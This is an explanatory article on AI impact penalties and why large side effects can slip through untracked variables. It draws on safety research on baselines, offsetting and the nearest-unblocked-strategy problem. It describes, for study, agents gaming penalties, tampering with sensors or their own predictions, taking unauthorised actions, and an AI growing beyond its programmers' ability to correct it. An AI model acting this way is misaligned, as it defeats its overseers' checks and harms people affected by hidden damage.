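# Large effects hidden in variables an impact measure does not track

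## How an impact penalty sees the world

An impact penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers the agent's score in proportion to how much it changes the world, compared with what would otherwise have happened. AI safety researchers proposed it to discourage side effects, which are unrequested changes that the task does not require, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase on its shortest route. To measure how much the world changed, a designer needs a description of the world, which in practice is a finite list of variables. Changes outside the list do not add to the penalty, so a plan can have very large effects there and still count as low-impact.

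### Why penalise impact in general

The case for a general impact penalty starts from goals that look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, filter spam from an account or cure one person's cancer. A weak system would improve a production line, sort messages or look for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful system could make more paperclips by seizing the Earth's resources than by running a factory well, stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or eliminate the cancer by killing the patient.

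Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if we add the missing prohibitions one by one (make paperclips, and don't kill anyone, and don't imprison anyone), the list has to keep growing as the AI's power grows. The problem arises well below superhuman power. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and the designer may not manage to name everything it could harm. An objective that mentions only the box gives no weight to anything else in the room, so the robot may cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on the box. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, judge explicit lists of constraints to be labour-intensive and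 brittle.

There is also an argument from simplicity. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, says that which variables matter depends on human values in all their detail, so no compact rule generates the list of bad effects. There might be a compact rule for "have fewer side effects". For example, a low-impact agent asked to paint all cars pink should avoid paint made of self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating afterwards, even if its designers never thought of nanomachines. Arbital presents such a rule as a hope and concedes that nobody yet knows how to state it.

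Today's agents show a milder version of the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and checked every change they made against those the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of the second figure came from guessing at ambiguous requests, and it falls to 4.1% on the unambiguous tasks. The unauthorised changes were not necessarily harmful.

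A list of permissions works there because the agent can only write to three tools. On live websites, it is harder to say in advance what could go wrong. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, often cannot be anticipated when a scoring rubric is written before the run. They added a separate pass over the finished run to look for these side effects.

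### The formula and its three choices

Armstrong and Levinstein leave the goal alone and subtract the impact:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the impact measure, and μ (mu) is the number of task points subtracted per unit of impact. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected U.

The task score u needs a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise the agent could accept a large penalty in exchange for a still larger gain on the task. In 2012 Armstrong posted a first version of the scheme, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, in which the agent earns points for each paperclip up to a thousand and none after that. Suppose that each clip is worth one point and that μ is 10,000. (These numbers, like those in the other worked examples here, are invented.) The task is then worth at most 1,000 points, and any plan with R above 0.1 incurs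 a penalty larger than that. If doing nothing earns no clips and no penalty, it beats every such plan. The ceiling on u, divided by μ, therefore limits how much impact the agent will accept.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) separates three decisions involved in any penalty of this type. The baseline is the world against which the agent's world is compared. The deviation measure turns the difference between the two into a number. The scale, μ in the formula above, sets how many task points are deducted per unit of deviation.

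Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turned on as their baseline. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the noise blocks it. The AI counts as "on" if the signal gets through and "off" if it doesn't.

If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the penalty also counts changes that would have happened without the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eaten sushi counted as a change. A do-nothing baseline removes that incentive,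 since the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But it can create an incentive for offsetting, in which the agent disturbs something and then returns it to its baseline value. In a second toy environment, the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as the vase would have done without the agent. A third baseline avoids this by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three baselines and chooses the third.

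The scale of the penalty determines which changes are worth making. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are equally irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. If the shortcut through the vase earns 1 point, the omelette earns 50, and the penalty for either breakage is 10, the agent walks around the vase and breaks the eggs. If the penalty is 60, the agent doesn't make the omelette.

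Finding a good value of μ is hard in practice. One could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take μ past the safe range into the dangerous one. The trade-off between safety and usefulness also appears with language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, and penalised favours that harmed an absent team. Harm among what the paper calls trap favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The penalty targeted a harm specified in advance, so the result is relevant to choosing a penalty's scale but is little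 evidence about penalising impact in general.

### The state description

The deviation measure compares the values of a list of variables, called the state description. Changing a variable on the list, or a tracked variable, can raise the penalty, while changing only untracked variables adds nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the description as a set of functions φ₁, …, φ_N. Each takes a complete state of the world and returns one number, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then a distance between two lists of these numbers, one for the world in which the agent acts and one for the baseline.

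Armstrong and Levinstein argue against comparing the worlds in full, because everything an agent does, or doesn't do, has some physical effect, and the differences compound over time. A more technical obstacle is that a completely specified world either contains the running AI or does not, so it has zero probability on one side of the comparison. At full detail, the "on" worlds and the "off" worlds therefore have no members in common, however carefully the agent behaves.

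Coarse graining avoids this problem by treating all worlds with the same values of the tracked variables as one world. If V_w is the list of tracked values in world w, then worlds v and w are equivalent exactly when V_v = V_w. Each group of equivalent worlds is called a cell. A world with the AI and a world without it can now fall into the same cell, so it makes sense to ask whether that cell is as likely with the AI on as with it off.

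The penalty depends heavily on which variables define the cells. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is always changing if the description records the position of its blades but constant if the description records only whether it is running. According to Armstrong's 2012 post, the grouping can go wrong by separating worlds that people consider virtually identical or by putting together worlds that people would find very different. The first error penalizes the agent for trivial changes, and the second leaves large effects unpenalized.

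Tests of software agents also rely on descriptions of state, but they use them to grade the agent, whereas an impact penalty would adjust its objective. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) compares the change in a website's stored data with the entries the agent had to produce and the ones it had to leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent that also marks an unrelated message fails. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checks only whether the requested record exists at the end, so an agent that also creates a second, unwanted record still passes, because the second record is untracked. A separate audit of the agents' requests found few writes that the task did not call for, but the tasks were short and confined to a single platform.

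### Computing the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest penalty compares the two probabilities cell by cell and keeps the largest gap:

R = max over cells c of | P(c | on) − P(c | off) |

The agent uses its own predictions, so nobody has to measure the variables. It estimates how likely each cell is with itself on and with itself off, then subtracts one probability from the other. This order matters in chaotic systems. Suppose the agent suspects that its activity will move a hurricane but can't predict where. If it estimated the difference between the two futures directly, the result would be large, because the hurricane ends up in different places. But the probability of a hurricane in any given place is about the same whether the agent is on or off, so subtracting the probabilities gives almost nothing, as it should for an effect that the agent can neither foresee nor aim. Lindner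 and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities for this reason, though in 2021 they knew of no working impact penalty that did so.

Both terms are probabilities, so this R cannot exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein introduce the penalty as unbounded. The ceiling on u therefore matters more. With μ at 10,000, the penalty is at most 10,000 points, and without a ceiling on u the agent would accept the maximum impact to gain 10,001 paperclips.

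For example, an agent might have to clean a workshop where the only tracked variable is whether a vase is intact. This gives two cells, "intact" and "broken". The vase survives with probability 0.99 if the agent is off and 0.60 if the agent is on and hurrying. The gap is 0.39 for both the "intact" cell and the "broken" cell (0.01 against 0.40), so R = 0.39. If μ is 100, the penalty is 39 points.

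Suppose the agent now saves time by tipping used solvent into a nearby river. The worlds "vase intact, river clean" and "vase intact, river polluted" have the same value of the one tracked variable, so they share a cell, and the probability of that cell is still 0.60. R therefore stays at 0.39, and the penalty stays at 39 points.

Tracking the river as well splits each cell in two. Say the river stays clean with probability 0.98 if the agent is off and 0.05 if it is on, independently of the vase:

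| Cell | P(cell, off) | P(cell, on) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, river clean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Vase intact, river polluted | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Vase broken, river clean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Vase broken, river polluted | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

R is now 0.94 and the same behaviour costs 94 points. The agent has done nothing different. Only the list has changed.

If a plan leaves the probability distribution of the tracked variables the same as it would be with the agent off, then every gap is zero and R = 0, whatever else the plan does. The converse also holds, because if the largest gap is zero, all the gaps are zero. A penalty of zero therefore guarantees only that the agent expects the tracked variables to turn out as they would have anyway, and the plan could still have large effects on the rest of the world.

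A change to an untracked variable can still raise the penalty R through its effects on tracked ones. If the description includes the price of fish at a downstream market, and the agent foresees that pollution will push the price up, R rises even though the river itself is not on the list. This is partly why Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or even billions of diverse variables. Measures that compare two distributions give exactly zero when the distributions match. Naiff and Goel's version, an average distance between two lists of values, can be positive even then, because two random draws from the same distribution usually differ, but pollution that affects no tracked variable still adds nothing to it. Penalties on lost reachability or changed attainable utility compare what the agent could still bring about, rather than the values of listed variables.

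In theory, a plan with almost no penalty could still be disastrous. Armstrong granted in a 2012 post that an AI could take over the cosmos while leaving GDP figures, or the number of funny cat pictures people view, much as they would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein also accept that an extremely powerful AI could seize control and set the tracked variables to any values it wanted. They hope for protection earlier, while the AI is still gathering power, because it should be unable to do so without disturbing some of the variables if enough are tracked.

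## What counts as a hidden effect, and what is a different failure

An effect is hidden if people who understood it would call it large, but the penalty for it is small because the change lies in untracked variables. Examples are the river that the workshop agent pollutes without penalty and a takeover of the cosmos that leaves GDP figures unchanged. Adding the river to the list of tracked variables raised the penalty for the same behaviour from 39 points to 94. A penalty can also be small for other reasons, which need other repairs. If no addition to the list would raise the penalty, the failure is of a different kind.

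An agent can cause a hidden effect without concealing anything. It may predict the pollution perfectly and report it truthfully to anyone who asks. A competent agent can also cause one. Lindner and colleagues restrict their study to side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible plan for the stated objective, which excludes accidents during learning. Hidden effects meet this criterion, because a better planner with the same objective has no more reason to avoid polluting the river.

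### Who decides that an effect is large

The first condition depends on human values, which physical measures can't replace. Armstrong and Levinstein want "no important impact". Moving the US president's atoms slightly to the left of where they would have been matters little, while eliminating all humans matters a lot. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone alive would be trivial by comparison. Restricting the description to large objects doesn't help, because planets are large.

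Whether a plan has a large effect also depends on whom we ask. Turner (2019) points out in *Deducing Impact* that a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are running late and hardly matters to anyone else.

Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about how large an effect is than about whether it is good. They say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, but not that it was desirable. Where people still disagree about size, they suggest using the highest rating anyone gives. If the late commuter rates the jam 8 out of 10 and a neighbour rates it 1, the rating is 8. This rule is cautious, but across a whole population it might class almost every effect as large. It also works only for effects that somebody has thought to rate.

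These people have no input into the penalty while the agent is running. The designers apply their values once, when they choose the variables and their weights, and after that the agent only computes differences. Lindner and colleagues divide a complete objective into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat everything else. A penalty on change is a rough approximation of the environment part. It relies on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so change is usually bad. But the penalty measures only how much has changed, and people also care whether the change is good, neutral or bad.

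### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system can make the product through several reactions, each of which produces a different mix of waste. Its reward is proportional to the production rate. To protect the surroundings, the designers subtract a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle. Some waste products, such as oxygen, are harmless and others are toxic, but the penalty does not account for toxicity.

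Suppose reactions A and B each make product worth 100 points, but A also produces 10 kg of harmless waste and B produces 2 kg of toxic waste. If each kilogram of waste lowers the score by μ points, A scores 100 − 10μ, B scores 100 − 2μ, and an idle plant scores 0.

| μ | Reaction A | Reaction B | Idle | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | A or B |
| 1 | 90 | 98 | 0 | B |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 | B |
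| 40 | −300 | 20 | 0 | B |
| 50 | −400 | 0 | 0 | B or idle |
| 60 | −500 | −20 | 0 | Idle |

B scores 8μ higher than A, so the system chooses B for every μ above 0 until the plant shuts down at μ = 50. A designer who raises μ out of concern about pollution only widens that gap, and no value of μ makes the system select A. The penalty creates the preference for the toxic reaction, because without it the system would have no reason to choose that reaction over the equally productive harmless one.

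Lindner and colleagues blame the deviation measure, which treats all waste alike. One could also blame the state description, which omits toxicity. The two diagnoses can be told apart if the designers track toxic and harmless waste separately and count each kilogram of toxic waste k times. B's penalty is then 2kμ, against 10μ for A. With k = 1, the system still prefers B, even though it now tracks toxic waste. It prefers A to B only when k is above 5. With k = 20, the plant runs reaction A for any μ between 0 and 10. Tracking a variable makes it possible to penalise an effect, but the designers still have to decide how much the effect matters. With k = 1, toxic waste is tracked but given too little weight, so it is no longer a hidden effect.

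The penalty can also be too strict because it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues note that if the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

### Offsetting

The agent that rescues the vase from the conveyor belt and then puts it back to break is a pure case of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues found that this depended on whether the penalty applied to the rescue itself. With the do-nothing baseline, every version that penalised differences in both directions led to offsetting, while versions that penalised only irreversible losses did not. Under those versions, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty because the agent could always put it back, so there was nothing to offset.

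Tracking more variables would not save this vase, because returning it to the belt brings the world closer to the baseline no matter how much detail we use to describe the world.

An example from Arbital is both offsetting and a hidden effect. An AI cures cancer and then kills a corresponding number of people to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been. This is offsetting because the AI restores a tracked variable, and it is a hidden effect because the statistics record how many people die but not who they are. Tracking each person separately would remove the hidden effect but not the offsetting. Killing a healthy stranger would then count as a new difference from the baseline and raise the penalty, but the AI could still kill the cured patients without raising it, because they die in the baseline too.

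Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, because the wind may otherwise knock over a vase inside. They conclude that an agent should reverse the steps it took to complete its task, such as opening the door, but should not undo the consequences of the task, such as a vase being safe when the task was to rescue it. In their account, harmful offsetting arises because designers reward a sign that the task is done but not the consequences that made it worth doing. This is also an omission, but in the task score u rather than the state description.

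### Effects that the penalty registers but does not prevent

If μ is too low, an agent may cause a tracked effect and accept the penalty. In the workshop example, with both the vase and the river tracked, R is about 0.38 if the hurrying agent disposes of its solvent properly and 0.94 if it tips the solvent into the river. If dumping saves the agent time worth 20 points, it won't dump at μ = 100, where dumping adds 56 points to the penalty, but it will at μ = 10, where dumping adds 5.6. The designers can solve this problem by raising μ. That doesn't help when only the vase is tracked, because dumping then adds nothing to the penalty at any μ.

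Other failures also have causes unrelated to which variables the measure tracks. A saturated penalty, one equally large for every action, gives the agent no reason to spare even a river that the measure tracks. And if a penalty limits only what the agent itself can achieve, the agent may get around it by building a subagent, whose abilities the penalty does not measure.

### Misreported variables

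An agent can also make a tracked variable appear to have its baseline value when it does not. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In a toy environment from the paper, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can cover parts of its view with fake diamonds. The paper defines this type of tampering as changing the relationship between the observations and the relevant features of the world beyond the range that the designers intended. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case of an AI that manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result.

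In the workshop, the equivalent would be to break the vase and put a photograph of an intact one in front of the camera that monitors it. The vase's entry on the list would then be false, whereas every entry is true when the agent pollutes an untracked river. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction between tampering and other ways of gaming an objective. Hidden effects are among the other ways, because the agent benefits by bringing about a state of the world that the objective scores too highly, without touching a sensor.

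Whether an effect is hidden or the AI has tampered with a sensor depends on what the designers take the variable to be. Armstrong and Levinstein would let them define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the output along a particular wire. They think the variables need not be perfectly defined, because the protection comes from having so many of them. Suppose an AI wrecks the exchange and feeds plausible numbers into the wire. If the tracked variable is the signal on the wire, its recorded value is accurate and the exchange itself is untracked, so the collapse is a hidden effect. If the tracked variable is the price, and the wire is only a way of reading it, the AI has tampered with a sensor. Everitt and colleagues notice the same ambiguity when a picture is placed in front of a camera. The camera still shows what is in front of it, so placing the picture there is tampering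 only if the designers wanted the camera to report something else.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty uses the AI's own predictions, so the AI could also reduce the penalty by altering the part of itself that makes them. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would want its future versions to be just as committed, so it would not tamper with its predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this fully reassuring, and they warn in particular against defining the predictor as the output of a certain box, since an AI can modify the box. Naiff and Goel think the incentive is stronger here than in ordinary reward tampering, because an agent that deceives itself about its impact gets a better score and is also freer to pursue its goals in the real world. In 2023 they found the literature on this problem lacking.

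In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed preventing sensor tampering by computing the score from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still correctly believe that they are pictures. The agent might then tamper with the model that produces its beliefs, but Everitt and colleagues show that it has no incentive to do so if it evaluates its future plans with its current model, the scoring rule stays fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The scoring rule must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Even if all of this works, hidden effects remain. An agent may know that the river is polluted, but a penalty computed only from its beliefs about the vase will not change.

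### Delayed and unforeseeable effects

Some effects begin in untracked variables and reach tracked ones much later. Suppose the solvent seeps through the soil and contaminates the town's wells in ten years, and the measure tracks the quality of the well water. Whether the contamination is a hidden effect depends on how far ahead the comparison extends. If it covers the tenth year and the agent foresees the seepage, the measure penalizes the agent for it now. If it stops after five years, the later state of the wells is effectively an untracked variable.

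A baseline that compares each step with doing nothing at that step can miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact immediately afterwards, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline, so a direct comparison never penalizes it. To catch such effects, they simulate two futures at each step, one following the action and one following inaction, and assume that the agent does nothing more in either. Comparing the two at a single later date would miss anything that happens after that date, so they add up the differences over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor γ (gamma) at each step.

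If we weight a tracked variable this way, a permanent change that begins after k steps counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the wells become contaminated after ten years. If a step is a year, the contamination keeps about 90% of its weight. If a step is a day, ten years is 3,650 steps, and the weight falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. The agent can then poison the wells with almost no penalty, even though the measure tracks their water quality.

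Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing more after its action. Under that assumption, an impact measure penalizes the shopping agent for the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, even if it is about to close the door. They propose simulating what the agent would go on to do.

An effect that the agent cannot foresee does not count as hidden. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Alice beats Bob partly because the voter had apricots instead of biscuits. People would call that a large consequence, yet the penalty for it is close to zero. Adding the winner to the tracked variables would not raise the penalty, because the AI cannot predict how the breakfast will affect the vote. The same is true of an unforeseeable hurricane. Armstrong and Levinstein think the penalty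 should be low here, since all sorts of minor events could swing such a close election. They add that the limits of an AI's foresight help to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones. An AI that could predict which breakfast elects Alice would be penalized for using that knowledge, provided that the measure tracks the election result.

Arbital raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the agent's knowledge with the world, and could make it acceptable to release environmental poisons as long as nobody knew who would be hurt. Suppose that a poison will sicken 1,000 of a city's million residents at random. A penalty that compares the residents one at a time registers a rise of only 0.001 in each person's risk. But the agent knows that the total will rise by 1,000, so a penalty that tracks the number of sick people registers the release. The harm is a hidden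 effect only under the first description. An effect falls outside the definition only if the agent can't predict it at any level of detail.

### Omission by accident and by design

Variables are often missing because nobody thought of them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. It may still drive through puddles at full speed and soak people on the pavement, which is optimal if only travel time counts. The paper also mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. Neither machine had an impact penalty, but anyone choosing the variables for such a penalty could leave the same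 gaps.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps. Side effects are hard to identify in advance, conditions in use differ from those in testing, and preferences vary between people and cultures. They also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as bad. A robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches. A variable can therefore be in the agent's model of the world but absent from the state description.

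Designers also leave variables out on purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it necessarily differs between the worlds where the AI is on and off. A whole region's consumption can still be tracked if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

A much larger deliberate gap is what they call the unsafe output channel. An AI that gives advice is useless if it has to pay for every consequence of being heard, so they exempt the content of its message. A second device sends a random message if the AI is off, which gives every possible message some probability in both cases. The penalty then compares worlds in which the same message O went out:

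R = max over cells c of | P(c | on, O) − P(c | off, O) |

People react to the message the same way whichever device sent it, so their reactions cancel out of the comparison. The penalty still covers anything the AI does by other routes, such as escaping and taking over resources. But if the message persuades a factory owner to dump solvent, the resulting pollution adds nothing to R, even if the river is on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and say the message can still be very dangerous. The designers know where this gap is and can check the messages, but if they closed it by putting the exempted effects back into the penalty, they would also lose the advice.

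Attempts to stop offsetting may also lead to deliberate exemptions. If an AI would undo a cancer cure to reduce its penalty, an obvious fix is to exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Arbital argues that this exempts too much. If the task is to paint cars pink, the exemption covers people noticing the new color, but it also covers the further spread of any self-replicating machines in the paint. Likewise, an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant could release radioactivity in the process without being penalized.

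## Why an optimising agent finds the route the penalty misses

A penalty changes which plans score highest, so it can lead an agent that looks for the highest-scoring plan to a gap in the state description. If agents fell into such gaps only by chance, a list that covered 99% of the ways to cause harm would prevent roughly 99% of the harm. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an optimising agent will tend to replace a forbidden plan with the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the most similar plan that the prohibition fails to cover.

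### The heroin story and its general form

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of people's brain states. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it does so.

The AI turns to cocaine. When the programmers penalise every drug on the official schedule, it looks into inventing an unlisted one. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and when they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans. After one more exchange, over an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. Then it becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it notices that no penalty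 stops it from altering people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and looking after the twitching bodies.

The programmers in the story have the advantage of being able to see the AI's plans and, until the end, change its goals. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end better if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

In general form, the AI starts round i with an objective Uᵢ. Its best available plan, Xᵢ, is one that people find unacceptable. They write a penalty Pᵢ, which is negative for the plans they want to exclude and zero for all others, and add it to the objective:

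Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

The AI's best plan is now acceptable, so the patch Pᵢ appears to have worked. Yudkowsky worries about this period in particular, because developers under pressure to get the current system working now will treat the patch as a success. Later the AI gains new abilities or thinks of new options, and its best plan becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid Pᵢ.

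The new plan tends to resemble the old one because whatever made Xᵢ score well usually makes its close variants score well too. Stuart Armstrong argues similarly in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the AI was attempting the bad behaviour because it was valuable, so some similar behaviours are probably valuable too. The patch also fails if the next-best plan is harmful in an entirely different way.

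### When the argument holds

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the system searches for plans that meet some criterion, that the domain is too rich to check completely, and that nobody has given the system an exact definition of what people value in that domain.

If something blocks X, a search over consequences moves on to any similar X′ that leads to the same goal. A machine that follows a fixed script has no such alternative and fails when someone removes a step. Even a poor search can find a substitute. Yudkowsky describes an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same strange reasons. People behave similarly when they expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law rather than its spirit. After a legislature outlaws a profitable practice,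 they very often switch to a similar one that barely complies.

The argument fails for tic-tac-toe because the domain is too small. A designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose, so one prohibition is enough. Nobody can check all the ways to make a brain register happiness in the same way.

Chess is also far too large to check, but the argument still fails there because a chess program has an exact definition of which final positions count as a win. Its programmers don't need endless patches against bad moves, because that definition already counts against them, and a stronger search selects fewer of them.

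Human values provide no definition of that kind. Yudkowsky's example is the word "poisonous", which sounds like one property but covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. "Do X, but not in some weird, low-value way" likewise sounds simple to people who already know what they value. An agent without that knowledge has only the words, or a few labelled examples, and these fit many different boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable ways of doing X.

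An agent with an impact penalty still searches, and the penalty is meant for rich domains. If designers had the compact rule for "have fewer side effects" hoped for on Arbital, they wouldn't need the missing definition of values, and the argument would be much weaker. A list of variables doesn't remove that need, because designers have to use those same undefined values to choose which variables to include.

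### The penalty as a patch

According to Arbital's page on low impact, if the best plan for the task has a high impact, the best plan under the penalty may be a similar one that avoids it through a gap in the definition of impact. The agent's incentive to find such a gap depends on how much a perfect penalty would have reduced the utility it could achieve.

Suppose the workshop agent can dispose of its used solvent in three ways. Tipping it into the river saves time worth 20 points, pouring it into a pit in the woods saves 18, and taking it to a licensed depot saves nothing. As before, μ is 100, and tracking the river adds 56 points to the penalty for dumping there. The designers don't track the soil in the woods, and nothing from the pit reaches the river.

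| Disposal | Time saved | Net gain, river untracked | Net gain, river tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 20 | 20 | −36 |
| Pit in the woods | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the designers add the river to the list, the agent switches to the pit and loses only 2 points. Under a perfect penalty it would have used the depot, so it gains 18 points from the leak.

The agent switches routes because the penalty applies to the tracked route and not the untracked one, not because it wishes to conceal anything. Raising μ only increases the penalty on the tracked route.

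The new route may also do more damage than the old one, as when the penalty on waste led to the toxic reaction being used at the chemical plant. If the pit drains into the town's wells, people might have preferred the polluted river, but the agent's score includes no comparison of the two harms.

An impact penalty has one advantage over the patches in the heroin story. Most of those patches describe something the AI does, so it can arrange for a machine or a paid human to do it instead, whereas a tracked variable describes the world. Suppose the designers had tracked the number of people using heroin. The machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign would all have raised the penalty, because each pushes that number above its baseline. Cocaine, the newly invented drug and the brain's own opiates would not have raised it. Tracking a variable therefore covers every route by which the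 agent expects to change it, including routes the designers never imagined, but not routes through other variables.

A more capable agent might predict that solvent from the pit will eventually reach the tracked river, in which case using the pit would also raise the penalty. But as Arbital points out, a more capable agent also has more options, and some of the new ones may carry a low penalty for reasons nobody foresaw.

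### How many patches it takes

Suppose the best acceptable plan for a task scores 8, and that there are m harmful variants of another plan, all scoring between 8 and 10. Each patch removes whichever variant the agent is currently using. After k patches the agent moves to the next-highest variant, and it turns to the acceptable plan only when k = m. If there are 19 variants, scoring 9.9, 9.8 and so on down to 8.1, the process runs as follows:

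| Patches so far | Agent's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st harmful variant | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2nd harmful variant | 9.8 |
| 10 | 11th harmful variant | 8.9 |
| 18 | 19th harmful variant | 8.1 |
| 19 | Acceptable plan | 8.0 |

After 18 patches the designers have blocked about 95% of the harmful variants, and the agent still acts harmfully every time. Its score has fallen, but the last variant may do as much damage as the first. The designers don't know m, so they can't tell whether the next patch will be the last. If the agent becomes more capable, new variants scoring above 8 may appear.

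Broader patches would greatly reduce the number needed. If each one removed at least half of the remaining variants, five would clear all 19, and ten would clear 1,000. Improving the acceptable plan also helps. If it scored 9.5, only the four variants scoring higher would need patches.

If the acceptable plan scored 10, no harmful plan would beat it. The agent has no incentive to take an untracked route that gains nothing for the task. If the depot were next door to the workshop and using it also saved 20 points, the agent would have no reason to visit the woods. This is another argument for a ceiling on the task score, because once an acceptable plan reaches the ceiling, a harmful one can't score higher.

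A ceiling may not remove the pressure completely, since the agent maximises an expected score. Arbital cites the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1,000 points, a modest plan fills it with probability 0.999, and a drastic plan fills it with probability 0.9999. The drastic plan's expected score is 0.9 points higher. The penalty for even a small tracked effect would outweigh that gain, but if all the plan's effects are untracked, 0.9 points is enough to make the agent prefer it. If the gain is exactly zero, the agent is indifferent between the plans, so it still has no reason to avoid the harmful one.

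### Eurisko and the changing rules

A commenter on Armstrong's post cites Eurisko, a program that invented and tested its own rules of thumb, as a real case of an AI that kept finding a nearby unblocked strategy. Douglas Lenat of Stanford, who wrote Eurisko, described the episode in 1983, and his account supports only part of that reading.

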